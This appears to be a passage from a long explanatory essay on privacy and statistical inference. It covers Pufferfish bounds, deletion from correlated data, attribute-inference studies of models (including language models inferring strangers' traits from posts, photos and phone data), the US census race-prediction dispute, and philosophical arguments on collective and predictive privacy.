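Pr[M(D) = ω] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = ω]

for every output ω, where the secret is true in D and its paired alternative is true in D′. This is the inequality from differential privacy, except that D and D′ may differ in more than one record. Every dataset needs at least one such partner, which could have produced all the same outputs with similar probabilities.

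The decoy mechanism fails this test. Suppose D is the left-hand dataset in the table. The right-hand dataset in the first run could also have produced the first output, but it could not have produced the second, because the mechanism always publishes the real dataset and the second output does not include it. No other dataset could have produced every output that D can, so repeated runs eventually eliminate all the alternatives.

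These results cover the definition without δ, and Bai and colleagues conjecture that similar ones hold with it. Their practical advice is to use an ordinary differentially private mechanism and calculate what Pufferfish guarantee it provides. The calculation relies on what they call an influence curve. For a given secret, set aside the b entries most closely related to it. The value a(b) is the natural logarithm of the most by which all the remaining entries, if published exactly, could change the odds between the secret and its alternative. The guarantee is then

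ε_Pufferfish = b × ε_DP + a(b)

where ε_DP is the differential privacy parameter for a single entry. The formula charges the group privacy rate for the b closest entries and a fixed amount for all the others. It holds for every b, so the data holder can use whichever gives the smallest total.

Suppose a long health diary records whether someone was ill or well each day. The two states are equally common overall, and each day's entry matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. The secret is whether the person was ill on one particular day, and the release has ε_DP = 0.1.

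| Entries set aside (b) | b × ε_DP | a(b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.77 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 1.41 |

The best choice is to set aside nine days, the secret day and the four on each side of it. The release can then change the odds about that day by a factor of at most e^(0.9 + 0.31) = e^1.21, or about 3.4. A second release adds another 0.9 to the exponent but not another 0.31, so the exponent for both releases is 2.11.

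The formula also works for a secret about an outsider, because its derivation uses only the mechanism's response to entries it reads. For Maria and the undecided insurer, a(0) is the logarithm of 8.6, or 2.15. Setting aside 5,000 smokers' records doesn't help, because the other 5,000 still reveal the rate. The calculated guarantee stays at about 2.15 unless ε_DP is small enough to hide the pattern from the study's readers as well.

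### Deleting a record from correlated data

Deleting a person's record leaves them outside the data, but the remaining data may still reveal what the record contained. In *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much else the data holder would have to remove. They consider a sequence of yes-or-no entries in which each depends directly only on the one before, and assume that everyone knows the probabilities linking them. The holder deletes the first entry, then either releases each later entry unchanged or replaces it with a redaction mark, without looking at the other entries. They measure leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the result can change the odds about the deleted entry, and utility as the expected share of later entries released.

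An example from *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows why the choice to redact an entry should depend on its value. The example has two entries, the first of which is private. A "yes" in the second would change the odds about the first by a factor of 2, and a "no" by a factor of 1.5. If the limit is e^0.5, or about 1.65, a holder who treats both values alike must always redact the second entry. A holder who redacts every "yes" and one "no" in eight can stay within the limit and release the entry 58% of the time. The holder must redact some "no" entries because otherwise a redaction mark would always mean "yes".

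Massny and colleagues find the best possible mechanism of this kind for longer sequences. At each entry, it either uses some of the permitted leakage to release that entry more often or saves it for later entries. They plot the resulting trade-off for ten entries after the deleted one, in a sequence where a "no" is followed by a "yes" 1% of the time and a "yes" by a "no" 80% of the time.

The simplest strategy in this setting is to redact the entries closest to the deleted one and release the rest. The stated probabilities determine how many entries must be redacted.

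| Entries redacted | Share released | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 times |
| First | 90% | 4.0 times |
| First two | 80% | 1.56 times |
| First three | 70% | 1.11 times |

Deleting only the requested entry therefore lets an observer change the odds about it by a factor of up to 20. The optimal mechanism does at least as well as this strategy at every level of leakage, and sometimes better. With a limit of 2.7, for example, the simple strategy has to redact the first two entries. If the holder instead always redacts the first entry, and redacts the second whenever it is a "yes" and 18% of the time when it is a "no", the share released rises from 80% to 88%, so the optimum is at least 88%. Massny and colleagues also find that their earlier method falls short of the optimum, particularly when the permitted leakage is small.

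### When the assumed priors are wrong

All these before-and-after guarantees depend on the list of priors. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that a definition built in their framework can be bad if it includes only one prior or leaves out reasonable ones. For instance, the redaction probabilities above are correct only if the entries are linked by the stated probabilities.

Bai and colleagues show that if the data holder underestimates the influence curve, the true guarantee is weaker than claimed by at most the gap between the assumed and true curves at the chosen b. They also show how to add a margin for such errors. If the assumed probabilities of the remaining data could be wrong by up to 20% in either direction, a(b) rises by the logarithm of 1.2/0.8, or about 0.41. In the diary example, that would raise the total from 1.21 to 1.62.

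The 20% margin is harder to justify than it sounds, because it applies to the joint probability of all the remaining entries. If a model's probability for each of 100 independent entries is off by 1% in the same direction, its joint probability is off by a factor of 2.7.

Leaving out a kind of observer can cause a larger error than getting a probability slightly wrong. A data holder who assumes that insurers already know the disease rate among smokers would calculate ε = 0, meaning the study reveals nothing about Maria. But for the insurer who is undecided between 1% and 15%, ε is about 2.15.

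## How well models infer the traits of people they never saw

The bounds so far limit what a release could reveal about an outsider in the worst case. Measuring what real models actually reveal is hard because a correct guess about a participant can come from memorization or statistical inference.

Yeom and colleagues measure how much more a model exposes participants than outsiders by subtracting an attack's accuracy on outsiders from its accuracy on participants. To measure how much the model exposes outsiders, we also need to know how well the attacker could guess without it. In an invented example, a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. An attacker who knows someone's age, weight and medicines uses the model to guess whether that person has diabetes. In this population, 30% of people have diabetes.

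| How the attacker guesses | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| "No diabetes" for everyone | 70% |
| From other statistics, without the model | 75% |
| With the model, about outsiders | 78% |
| With the model, about participants | 82% |

Being in the training data raises participants' exposure by 4 percentage points, from 78% to 82%, and differential privacy limits only this increase. Access to the model adds 3 points to what the attacker can infer about outsiders. The other 5 points between 70% and 78% were available before the hospital released anything. An evaluator who compared 82% with 70% would attribute 12 points to the participants' records, three times their actual contribution.

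Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, show how a weak baseline misleads. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone can guess a construction worker's sex with 98% accuracy. Compared with a coin toss, that accuracy looks like a serious leak from a dataset of professions, though it reveals nothing about any one record. Their baseline is therefore the best prediction any statistical method can make from the original data without the target's record. The choice of baseline has also been the central issue in a dispute over the privacy of US census data.

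Their measure also accounts for attacks that succeed on only a few people. An attack that exposes 2 people in 50 and fails on the rest has poor average accuracy, but those two people are still exposed. The measure combines precision, the share of guesses that are right, with recall, the share of people about whom the attacker makes a guess. In more than 25% of their test attacks, it showed a risk where the older comparison showed none.

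Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that a membership inference attack threatens privacy only if it reveals something that population statistics do not. They also adjust the attack's precision to account for members usually being a small share of the candidates. Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, and 100 out of 1,000 candidates are members. It flags 10 members and 9 non-members, so nearly half of the people it flags are not members.

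They add that membership can prove a trait only if the training data covers the whole population. Otherwise the matching record may belong to someone else with the same known features. None of the datasets in the attacks they reviewed meets that condition. But an insurer can raise a premium without being certain, and the experiments below concern guesses that are only better than they would otherwise have been.

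### Early attacks

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, built a working predictor of private traits from differentially private statistics alone. The main data were census-style records of 30,718 adults, and the targets were occupation and marital status. The method, a naive Bayes classifier, needs only counts, such as how many married people work more than 60 hours a week. For a person with known features t₁ to tₘ, it picks the value s of the hidden trait that makes

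Pr[s] × Pr[t₁ | s] × … × Pr[tₘ | s]

as large as possible, estimating each probability from the counts.

Each person appears in one count per feature, so with five known features the sensitivity is 5. At ε = 0.1 the noise therefore has scale 50, which hides any one adult's contribution but barely changes a count in the thousands.

Always guessing the most common value would be right 13% of the time for occupation and 45% for marital status. The classifier beat those rates, and the whole attack took about three seconds. Its accuracy fell only gradually as Cormode lowered ε to make the privacy guarantee stricter. It was about as accurate on people whose records Cormode had withheld as on those whose records were used to compute the counts. For about a quarter of the adults, it assigned a probability above 80% to a single marital status. Its accuracy on such predictions reached 85% in some tests.

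The attacker only needs to assume that the target resembles the people in the survey. Cormode points out that someone who could never afford to run a large genetic study can use its published results in the same way for free.

Kifer and colleagues took their example of Facebook Likes from a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and others, which did not use differential privacy. Kosinski's team had Likes, profiles and test results from about 58,000 volunteers, and tested their model on volunteers whose data had not been used to fit it. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, it was right 85% of the time.

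In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and others attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, based partly on a patient's genes. The attacker knows a patient's dose and some background details but not the patient's genetic variant. To infer it, they try each possible variant in the model, check which one leads to the known dose, and account for how common each variant is.

The attack was 22% more precise than guessing from the variants' overall frequencies, and Fredrikson and others concluded that the model endangered patients' privacy. But they had also run the attack on patients outside the training data, and Francis and Wagner point out that it was only 3% more precise for participants than for those patients. Francis and Wagner consider the original conclusion wrong. It was wrong as a finding about participants' records, but the same results show that the model exposed outsiders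 nearly as much as participants.

Fredrikson and others also trained differentially private versions of the dosing model. Privacy settings strict enough to stop the attack made the doses worse, and in simulated clinical trials they raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. The attack and the treatment both relied on the link between genes and dose, so noise that obscured this link weakened both.

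### Is it only imputation?

Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey data by predicting missing entries from known ones, a practice called imputation. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested whether attacks on trained models reveal more than imputation does. They used census records and Texas hospital records, and varied how much similar data the attacker had.

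Attackers who saw only a model's outputs mostly gained little from them when inferring whether hospital patients were Hispanic. About 28% of the patients were, so guessing that everyone was non-Hispanic was right 72% of the time. An earlier attack by Yeom and colleagues was right 58% of the time. The best attack combined the model's output with ordinary imputation and was right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for imputation alone.

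An attacker who can inspect the model's internal workings does better. Jayaraman and Evans looked for the neurons (the network's computing units) whose activity best tracked ethnicity. They then used each method to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates. The table shows the share of correct picks.

| Similar records the attacker has | Imputation without the model | Inspecting the model | Inspecting a model trained with ε = 1 |
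|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| 500 | 39% | 52% | 48% |
| 50 | 24% | 47% | 46% |

Attackers with 5,000 records of their own did not need the model. Without it, those with 50 records did slightly worse than picking at random, and the model nearly doubled their success by supplying the pattern they lacked. In the census data, where 6% of people were Asian, an attacker with 500 records picked correctly 25% of the time without the model and 82% with it.

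Training with differential privacy made little difference, as the last column shows. It did limit the gap between participants and outsiders, as intended. With the private hospital model, the attack was right for 49% of its picks among participants and 48% among outsiders. The attacker's advantage is therefore about 1 percentage point by Yeom and colleagues' measure, but 22 points when compared with what an attacker with 50 records could do without the model.

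Jayaraman and Evans also tried removing the most exposed patients from the training data. These were the patients, 39 on average, whom the attack identified as Hispanic and imputation did not. After they retrained the model without those records, the attack still identified about 23 of the 39, and another 11 patients were newly exposed.

### Language models and a stranger's words

The earlier attacks required somebody to collect data on a particular trait and fit a model to it. A general language model has already learned many patterns linking text to traits from its training data. The user only has to paste in what a stranger has written, and the model can apply those patterns to it.

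*Beyond Memorization* (Robin Staab and others, 2023) drew wide attention to models' ability to infer the traits of people they never saw. In one of its examples, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection to make a hook turn. The commenter names no city, but hook turns are characteristic of Melbourne. A model can infer the city without having seen anything by this commenter, because other people have written about Melbourne's roads.

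Staab and others tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles, according to *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026). People had labelled the profiles by hand for eight traits: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of them right on its first guess. Because human readers supplied the labels, the score mostly covers traits that a patient person could also have worked out. GPT-4 may well have trained on Reddit, so its training data could have included posts by some of these users, but Staab and others found that the results did not depend on verbatim memorization.

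The profiles are too sensitive to publish, so later studies use other material. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 social media users, with 500 posts and 1,569 generated images, and planted clues to 781 private traits. Because the users are invented, they aren't in any model's training data. About 63% of the traits could be inferred only by combining several posts. For example, a delivery screenshot, a favourite snack shop and a regular station together show where a user lives.

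A language model that read only the text recovered 34% of the traits. An agent that could also examine the images, search the web and consult maps recovered 63%. Peng and colleagues' own system, which used 2026 models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 71% by keeping a list of hypotheses and checking each against further evidence. A broad answer, such as the right country, counted as a success. A model planned and wrote the clues, which may have made them easier for other models to find than the traces real people leave.

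Models infer traits much less accurately when the text says little about its author. Tsaprazlis and colleagues gave models transcripts from podcasts and asked whether two speakers shared a sex, accent or age group. They report the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so guessing gives 50%. When the transcripts came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini's error rate for sex was about 38% and Llama 3.3's was 42%. The models also did better than chance on accent, but were close to chance on age. The age result is hard to interpret because software had estimated the ages from the recordings, and human listeners agreed with its labels only 64% of the time. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) also reports that the accuracy of GPT-5.2's inferences from conversations varied by trait.

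Naming the author of a text differs from inferring a trait because it usually helps to have seen the author's other writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 27% of the public texts it answered. Models were more accurate on material they had probably been more exposed to in training. Trait inference doesn't need that exposure, so staying out of the training data protects people less from trait inference than from being identified.

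People find it hard to predict these inferences. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from each. The participants did only a little better than chance, and when they rewrote the comments to block the inference, they succeeded in 28% of cases.

### Photographs

Models can also infer private traits from images. In a 2024 study by Tömekçe and others, which *MemLeak* (2026) cites, they did so from real photographs with 77.6% accuracy.

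Newer work focuses on location. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested models on 525 ordinary photographs that had no famous landmarks, signs revealing the location, or embedded coordinates. Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of them within a kilometre of where they were taken and 58% within 25 kilometres. GPT-5-mini placed 17% within a kilometre and 48% within 25 kilometres.

Such scores can mix the two sources of a correct guess, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?*. In a standard test of street photographs, 98% of the test images came from people who had other pictures in the training data, so a system could locate a photo by recognising the photographer's camera or habits. Jiang and colleagues retrained several systems on about 4 million images, none by the test photographers, and for comparison on an equally large random selection.

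PLONK, a specialised system, named the right country for 73% of images when it had trained on the random selection and for 47% when the photographers were absent from its training data. A simpler classifier fell from 59% to 20%. Removing photographers also removes some places, but PLONK still lost about 25 points on images from areas that the training data continued to cover. Much of the apparent ability to recognise places therefore came from training on other photographs by the same people. The 47% figure is the better estimate of how well PLONK can place a photograph by someone absent from its training data.

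On a sample of the same images, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country 66% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 58%, without using the test's training set. Jiang and colleagues conclude that standard rankings understate the risk from general models compared with specialised ones. That is probably right, although the two models may have been trained on some of the same public photographs, which would explain part of their lead.

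### Inferences from a phone

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what an app could infer from data that apps routinely request. They had 465 American adults install an app called PRIVA-SEE and give it access to their contacts, calendar, current location, photographs and, on iPhones, reminders. The app collected only ten photographs from each phone but chose those likely to be revealing, favouring screenshots and images in folders with names such as "private".

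Two freely available Llama models generated inferences about politics, health, relationships and other sensitive matters. The system then selected five for each person based on how sensitive, specific and likely to be true they were. Participants rated the selected inferences.

| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
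| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

About 11% of the inferences concerned medical conditions or mental health. One participant confirmed having ADHD and taking the drug the system had named. Some outputs, such as an insurance policy number, required no inference, but others did, as when the model inferred pregnancy from a calendar entry for an ultrasound.

Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that large data brokers correctly identified people's gender and age bracket 24.4% of the time on average. They take this as evidence that PRIVA-SEE outperforms traditional advertising profiles. The comparison is loose, because the two studies covered different people and traits, and PRIVA-SEE could offer some inferences and omit others.

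The 48.8% also has no baseline. An inference that someone is a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, probably with dependents, would be true of many Americans. To find out how much the phone data contributed, the researchers would have needed to show participants inferences drawn from someone else's data. But they had modest computing power and collected little data from each phone, so a large company could probably infer more.

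Many inferences extended to people other than the phone's owner. About 24% concerned "the user or someone close to them", nearly 10% a family member or relationship, and 2% a child, with some overlap. One inference, which the owner rated as accurate, was that the owner or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. The owner had agreed to the study, but relatives and friends had not, and they had no way to withhold calendar entries on the owner's phone.

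### Wrong guesses

Nearly a third of PRIVA-SEE's inferences were wrong to some degree. In a third of the errors that participants explained, the system got their income wrong, sometimes because it inferred a high income from a prosperous area. In another 12%, the information was true of someone else. For example, the system used photographs of one participant's daughter to infer that the participant had a personal connection to a horse.

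Even a model with high accuracy on a balanced test can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the trait is rare. Suppose 5% of people have a trait, and a model flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so about 70% of the people it flags don't have the trait. The 88% figure from the Likes study has this weakness because it measures how often the model can tell which of two men is gay when exactly one of them is, and gay men are a small minority of men.

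Even when Jayaraman and Evans's best-informed attacker named only the 100 patients it ranked most likely to be Hispanic, 38 of them were not. Some tests do not count false inferences. Peng and colleagues planted traits and scored their systems on how many they recovered, with no deduction for claims about anything else. When they removed the step that checks evidence, the share of traits recovered rose from 71% to 74%, but the answers became less specific. A system that guesses more can score higher on such a test while making more false claims about people.

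A false inference can do harm because others may act on it. Radway and colleagues note that buyers of personal data use it to decide who is eligible for public benefits, so an inflated estimate of someone's income could cost that person money they need. One participant in their study, whose income the system had overestimated, worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might reach the same conclusion. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones.

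People often never learn that a model has inferred something about them. If they do, and the inference is wrong, they may be able to correct it only by disclosing the true private information, for example by handing over a bank statement or a medical record.

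## Whether inferring a trait violates privacy

An insurer that reads the smoking study learns something about Maria, although she took no part in it. Nobody in the debate disputes this, but they disagree about whether anyone has violated her privacy or, if not, wronged her in some other way.

### The argument that it does not

Ten experts on differential privacy and cryptography set out the best-known defence of such inferences in a short public statement. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, describe Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who hears that he smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. Their argument that this does not violate his privacy has three premises:

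1. The conclusion does not depend on Mr. S's record. Researchers established the link between smoking and cancer before he was born.
2. The conclusion follows from a general fact and something the observer already knows about him. If he did not smoke, the same general fact would lead to a different prediction.
3. Research aims to find general facts like this one, so a rule against drawing conclusions from them would be a rule against research. Bun and colleagues write that it would "define science to be a privacy attack".

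Few people would deny that Mr. S's own record is irrelevant here, or that the link is a general fact. But to conclude from this that his privacy is intact, one must assume that privacy concerns only what a person's own record reveals, and critics reject that assumption.

### The census dispute

The statement was a reply to a study of the US census. The Census Bureau planned to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, replacing an older method that swapped some households' records between neighbouring areas. In April 2021 it released trial versions of the 2010 data, protected with differential privacy at ε = 4.5 and ε = 12.2, and asked for comments. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) sent a working paper, *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*. Most of it was about drawing electoral districts, but one part tested how well the new data could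 be used to predict a voter's race from a name and address.

The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of the voter's census block, a small area for which the Bureau publishes counts. It then adjusts for how common the voter's name is in each racial group:

Pr[race | name, block] ∝ Pr[race | block] × Pr[name | race]

Suppose a block is 60% Black and 40% White, and a surname is twice as common among Black people as among White people. The method gives a resident with that surname a 75% chance of being Black. If the same person moved to a block that was 10% Black and 90% White, the figure would drop to 18%.

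Kenny and colleagues applied the method to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter list includes each person's self-reported race. They published error rates in *Science Advances* that October (Kenny and colleagues, 2021). Their later reply to critics, *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022), added figures for predictions made without block data. The table shows the share of voters placed in the wrong group.

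| Names used | No block data | Old 2010 data | New data, ε = 12.2 | New data, ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 40.9% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| First and last | 27.5% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| First, middle and last | 19.0% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The new protection made almost no difference to the predictions. In the working paper, Kenny and colleagues took this as evidence that the new system "does not universally protect respondent privacy". But Bun and colleagues concluded from the same result that the data were still fit for use, because the system is meant to preserve statistical patterns while hiding individual records. They compared predicting race from name and address to predicting cancer risk from smoking. They argued that a prediction that changes when a voter moves house describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than a fact about the voter.

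The published version of Kenny and colleagues' paper says only that the new method may be no better than swapping at preventing accurate predictions of sensitive traits. In their reply, they admit that some of the working paper's language was too strong and agree that the predictions do not violate differential privacy. But they maintain that the public may care about absolute disclosure risk, the probability that an observer can assign to a person's trait given the release and everything else the observer knows. When the predictions used all three names, the Bureau's final system, with ε = 19.61, reduced the error rate from 19.0% to 10.2%.

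The fairest of the comparisons is with guessing "White" for everyone, which would be wrong about 30% of the time because about 70% of the voters are White. Predictions from last names alone are wrong more often than that, so using them as the baseline makes the block data look more revealing than they are.

Kenny and colleagues also report that the census data changed the estimated probability of one voter's race by a factor of more than 1,000. They say that differential privacy controls this ratio, but the guarantee does not limit what an observer learns about a voter from the neighbours' records.

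Bun and colleagues also overstate their case. They write that the system allowed these inferences without compromising any respondent's privacy. At ε = 12.2, the formal guarantee allows one person's record to make an output about 200,000 times as likely, so it cannot support that claim by itself. The comparison with smoking also fits some blocks better than others. In a block of 100 people, 60 of them Black, removing one Black resident's record barely changes the prediction for that resident. In a block of three people, only one of them Asian, removing that person's record would reduce the Asian share from a third to zero, so a prediction from exact counts would depend largely on that record.

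One could check this by recalculating each voter's prediction without that voter's record. Jessica Hullman, who supports the Bureau's change of method, wrote on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog that she could not tell whether Kenny and colleagues had tried to exclude the voters' own 2010 records.

Hullman accepts that the predictions are not a breach in the technical sense, but thinks the result matters for what the Bureau tells the public. The Bureau had justified the new system partly by running its own attack, which reconstructed individual records from published tables. That attack correctly recovered race and other details for 17% of people, or 58% with better names and addresses. People will be hard to persuade both that this is alarming and that predicting race correctly for about 90% of voters is no evidence of how well they are protected. Hullman writes that this may be true, but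 would not want to rely on the argument.

In a 2022 report that the Bureau commissioned, JASON, a group of scientific advisers, agreed with Kenny and colleagues about which risk matters. As Kenny and colleagues quote the report, JASON reasons that being in the census is no secret, because everyone is supposed to be in it, and that the Bureau should worry about whether its data improve inferences about individuals. This is close to Dalenius's standard, which the Bureau cannot meet while publishing accurate racial counts for small areas.

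### Whether privacy ends at a person's own record

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, argued that privacy should cover more than a person's own record. If Bob joins a social network, two of his friends may meet through him and connect, and deleting Bob's record leaves that connection in place. Kifer and Machanavajjhala therefore proposed hiding all evidence that Bob took part, including his effects on other people's records. This gives participants broader protection but doesn't protect Maria, because she had no effect on the smoking study.

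Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) go further in *Inferential or Differential*, where they quote an early defence of the narrower view in which a person who withdrew to a mountaintop cave is still exposed to whatever other people's records reveal. They reply that the person in the cave may have no control over this, but the publisher of the data does. That is true, but it shows only that the publisher could prevent the inference. Whether the publisher should do so depends on what else would be lost.

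In Wang and colleagues' main example, a hospital database contains 100 women from one postal district, 99 of whom have HIV. Anyone who knows that Alice is a woman from that district can infer that she almost certainly has it. Removing her record would leave 98 out of 99, and the inference would be just as strong. Adding noise at ε = 0.1 to both the number of women and the number with HIV does not reliably prevent the inference. Wang and colleagues treat the ratio of the noisy counts as accurate even with 100 women, but by their own formula it would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. With 1,000 women, the error would be about 2 points.

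Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, say that an accurate inference about Alice's HIV status breaches her privacy if she wants to keep that status private, even if her record is not in the data. They count a disclosure when the noisy answers accurately reveal the rate of a trait in a person's group and that rate is much higher than in the whole dataset. They show that such disclosures increase as the answers become more useful. They conclude that if such inferences violate privacy, differential privacy cannot offer both privacy and utility.

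Bun and colleagues could accept every calculation in that paper, because the disagreement cannot be settled mathematically. Both sides agree that anyone who can learn a pattern from a release can also apply it. Han and Wang treat this as a defect of differential privacy, while Bun and colleagues treat it as a reason not to call the inference a violation.

However, Alice's case weakens the premise about science. The HIV rate among 100 women in one postal district is far less general than the effect of smoking on the lungs. A hospital could withhold that rate and still publish what it learned about how HIV spreads or responds to treatment. The objection to forbidding science is strong for findings that hold across large populations, but much weaker for detailed breakdowns of small groups.

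Wang and colleagues also question what counts as already known. If an observer hears that someone has been tested for HIV ten times as often as average, that fact is revealing before the observer looks up any average. The privacy problem then lies in how the observer learned it, and a defender of statistical inference can agree.

### Learning a pattern and applying it

In *Predictive privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff distinguishes learning about a group from acting on an individual, two activities that are conflated in the argument about science. A study that finds disease in 15% of smokers provides knowledge about a group. An insurer that uses this knowledge to charge Maria more is acting on an individual, who either has the disease or does not. Mühlhoff calls the step from group knowledge to individual treatment the prediction gap.

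Under Mühlhoff's definition, someone violates predictive privacy when they use many other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person or group, without that person's or group's knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect somebody's wellbeing or freedom. The definition does not require the prediction to be correct or the person's record to be in the training data.

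Distinguishing between learning a pattern and applying it to someone answers the charge of forbidding science, because a society can let researchers publish the link between smoking and disease while restricting what insurers do with it. But the distinction is not enough by itself. A doctor who screens Maria for lung disease because she smokes also applies a pattern to an individual. Mühlhoff's definition excludes that case only because she knows about the prediction and wants it. Whether a prediction violates her privacy therefore depends much more on her wishes and the prediction's purpose than on the statistical step, which is the same for the doctor and the insurer.

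### When a few people's consent exposes everyone

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), describe a "tyranny of the minority". Once enough people have disclosed a trait along with their other data, a company can infer the trait for everyone else, so those who refused to disclose it gain little.

The minority who disclose can be very small, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many people disclose and hardly at all on their share of the population. If 1,000 randomly chosen smokers reveal whether they are ill, a company can typically estimate the rate of illness among smokers to within about one percentage point. If the company has a million customers who smoke, the other 999,000 can all refuse without making the estimate any worse.

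Differential privacy makes this problem harder to see. It gives each person little reason to refuse to take part, because one record has little effect on what an observer learns about anyone. No single participant's record does Maria noticeable harm, but together the records double the odds the insurer assigns to her being ill. As with pollution, individual decisions about whether to take part cannot control the total harm.

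The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), concludes that individual consent is the wrong tool. Privacy law mostly deals with the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data. Data also create "horizontal" relations between people who share some feature, since information from one can affect how a company treats another. Maria has a horizontal relation with every smoker in the study, though she has never met them. Viljoen does not regard such relations as wrong in themselves, but proposes institutions that can represent everyone affected when deciding what data to collect and for what purposes.

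### Collective privacy

Related arguments appear in *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot. Collective privacy is the claim that groups, or people as members of groups, have privacy interests that protecting individuals does not cover. This claim is unrelated to the formal property of differential privacy that gives a group of k records a guarantee of kε.

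In the weaker version of the claim, each smoker has an interest in what others can learn about smokers, because others will apply what they learn to each of them. In the stronger version, the group itself has a right to privacy, beyond the interests of its members. Floridi defends the stronger version with a comparison to fishing, in which a net is meant to catch the shoal even if each sardine thinks it is the target.

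The stronger claim is difficult to apply to the groups that models find. A tribe or congregation may have leaders who can object to a study, but people who buy a certain combination of groceries do not know they form a group, and nobody can speak for them. Members may also want different things. Research on smoking raised some smokers' premiums, but it also gave all of them a reason to stop. If the group had had a right to block the research, some members would have saved money, but others would have died. The weaker claim avoids this difficulty and is enough to explain why Maria has a stake in a study that does not include her.

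### The reply to privacy nihilism

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, dispute the view that improving AI makes this debate pointless. Some scholars reason that if a model can infer any trait from any data, specially protecting health records or religious beliefs is useless, because a company can infer them from shopping lists. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call giving up on categories of data for this reason "privacy nihilism", and argue that the premise that a model can infer any trait from any data is poorly supported.

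They mainly object to "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex concept onto data that have little to do with it. In one well-known study, online workers completed a depression questionnaire and shared their social media photographs, and a model learned to link their scores to the colours in the pictures. Clinicians use such questionnaires alongside interviews, medical history and examinations, so the model learned to predict a questionnaire score rather than a diagnosis.

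Engelmann and Nissenbaum find similar shortcuts elsewhere. Some projects ask workers to label the race of people in photographs and settle disagreements by majority vote, so the model learns what most labellers thought. Other projects infer movement from a phone's sensors and then emotion from movement. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time. A model may predict party allegiance from faces with 72% accuracy, but nobody can say what level of accuracy would show that faces reveal political beliefs.

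These criticisms refute the claim that everything reveals everything. Evidence on current models also suggests that they infer some traits much better than others. Language models recovered most of the traits assigned to invented social media users, but could hardly match speakers by age from podcast transcripts. Still, the criticisms do not apply to every sensitive inference. The North Carolina voters reported their own race, which gave the researchers a sound standard for testing their predictions. An observer can also guess correctly without understanding why a pattern holds, and even a baseless guess can harm someone if others act on it.

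Engelmann and Nissenbaum favour contextual integrity over relying on categories of data alone. In this theory, developed by Nissenbaum, privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its context. The type of information matters, but so do the people who send and receive it and what they use it for.

### Three hard cases

Mr. S is an easy case for Bun and colleagues because the pattern is general, his smoking may be visible to anyone, and the prediction leaves his health uncertain. The case is harder if the prediction is nearly certain. Han and Wang mention a retailer that identified a teenager's pregnancy before her father knew. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported how the American retailer Target made such predictions. Target started with women who had given their due dates in a baby-shower registry, found products they tended to buy, and looked for the same purchases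 among other customers.

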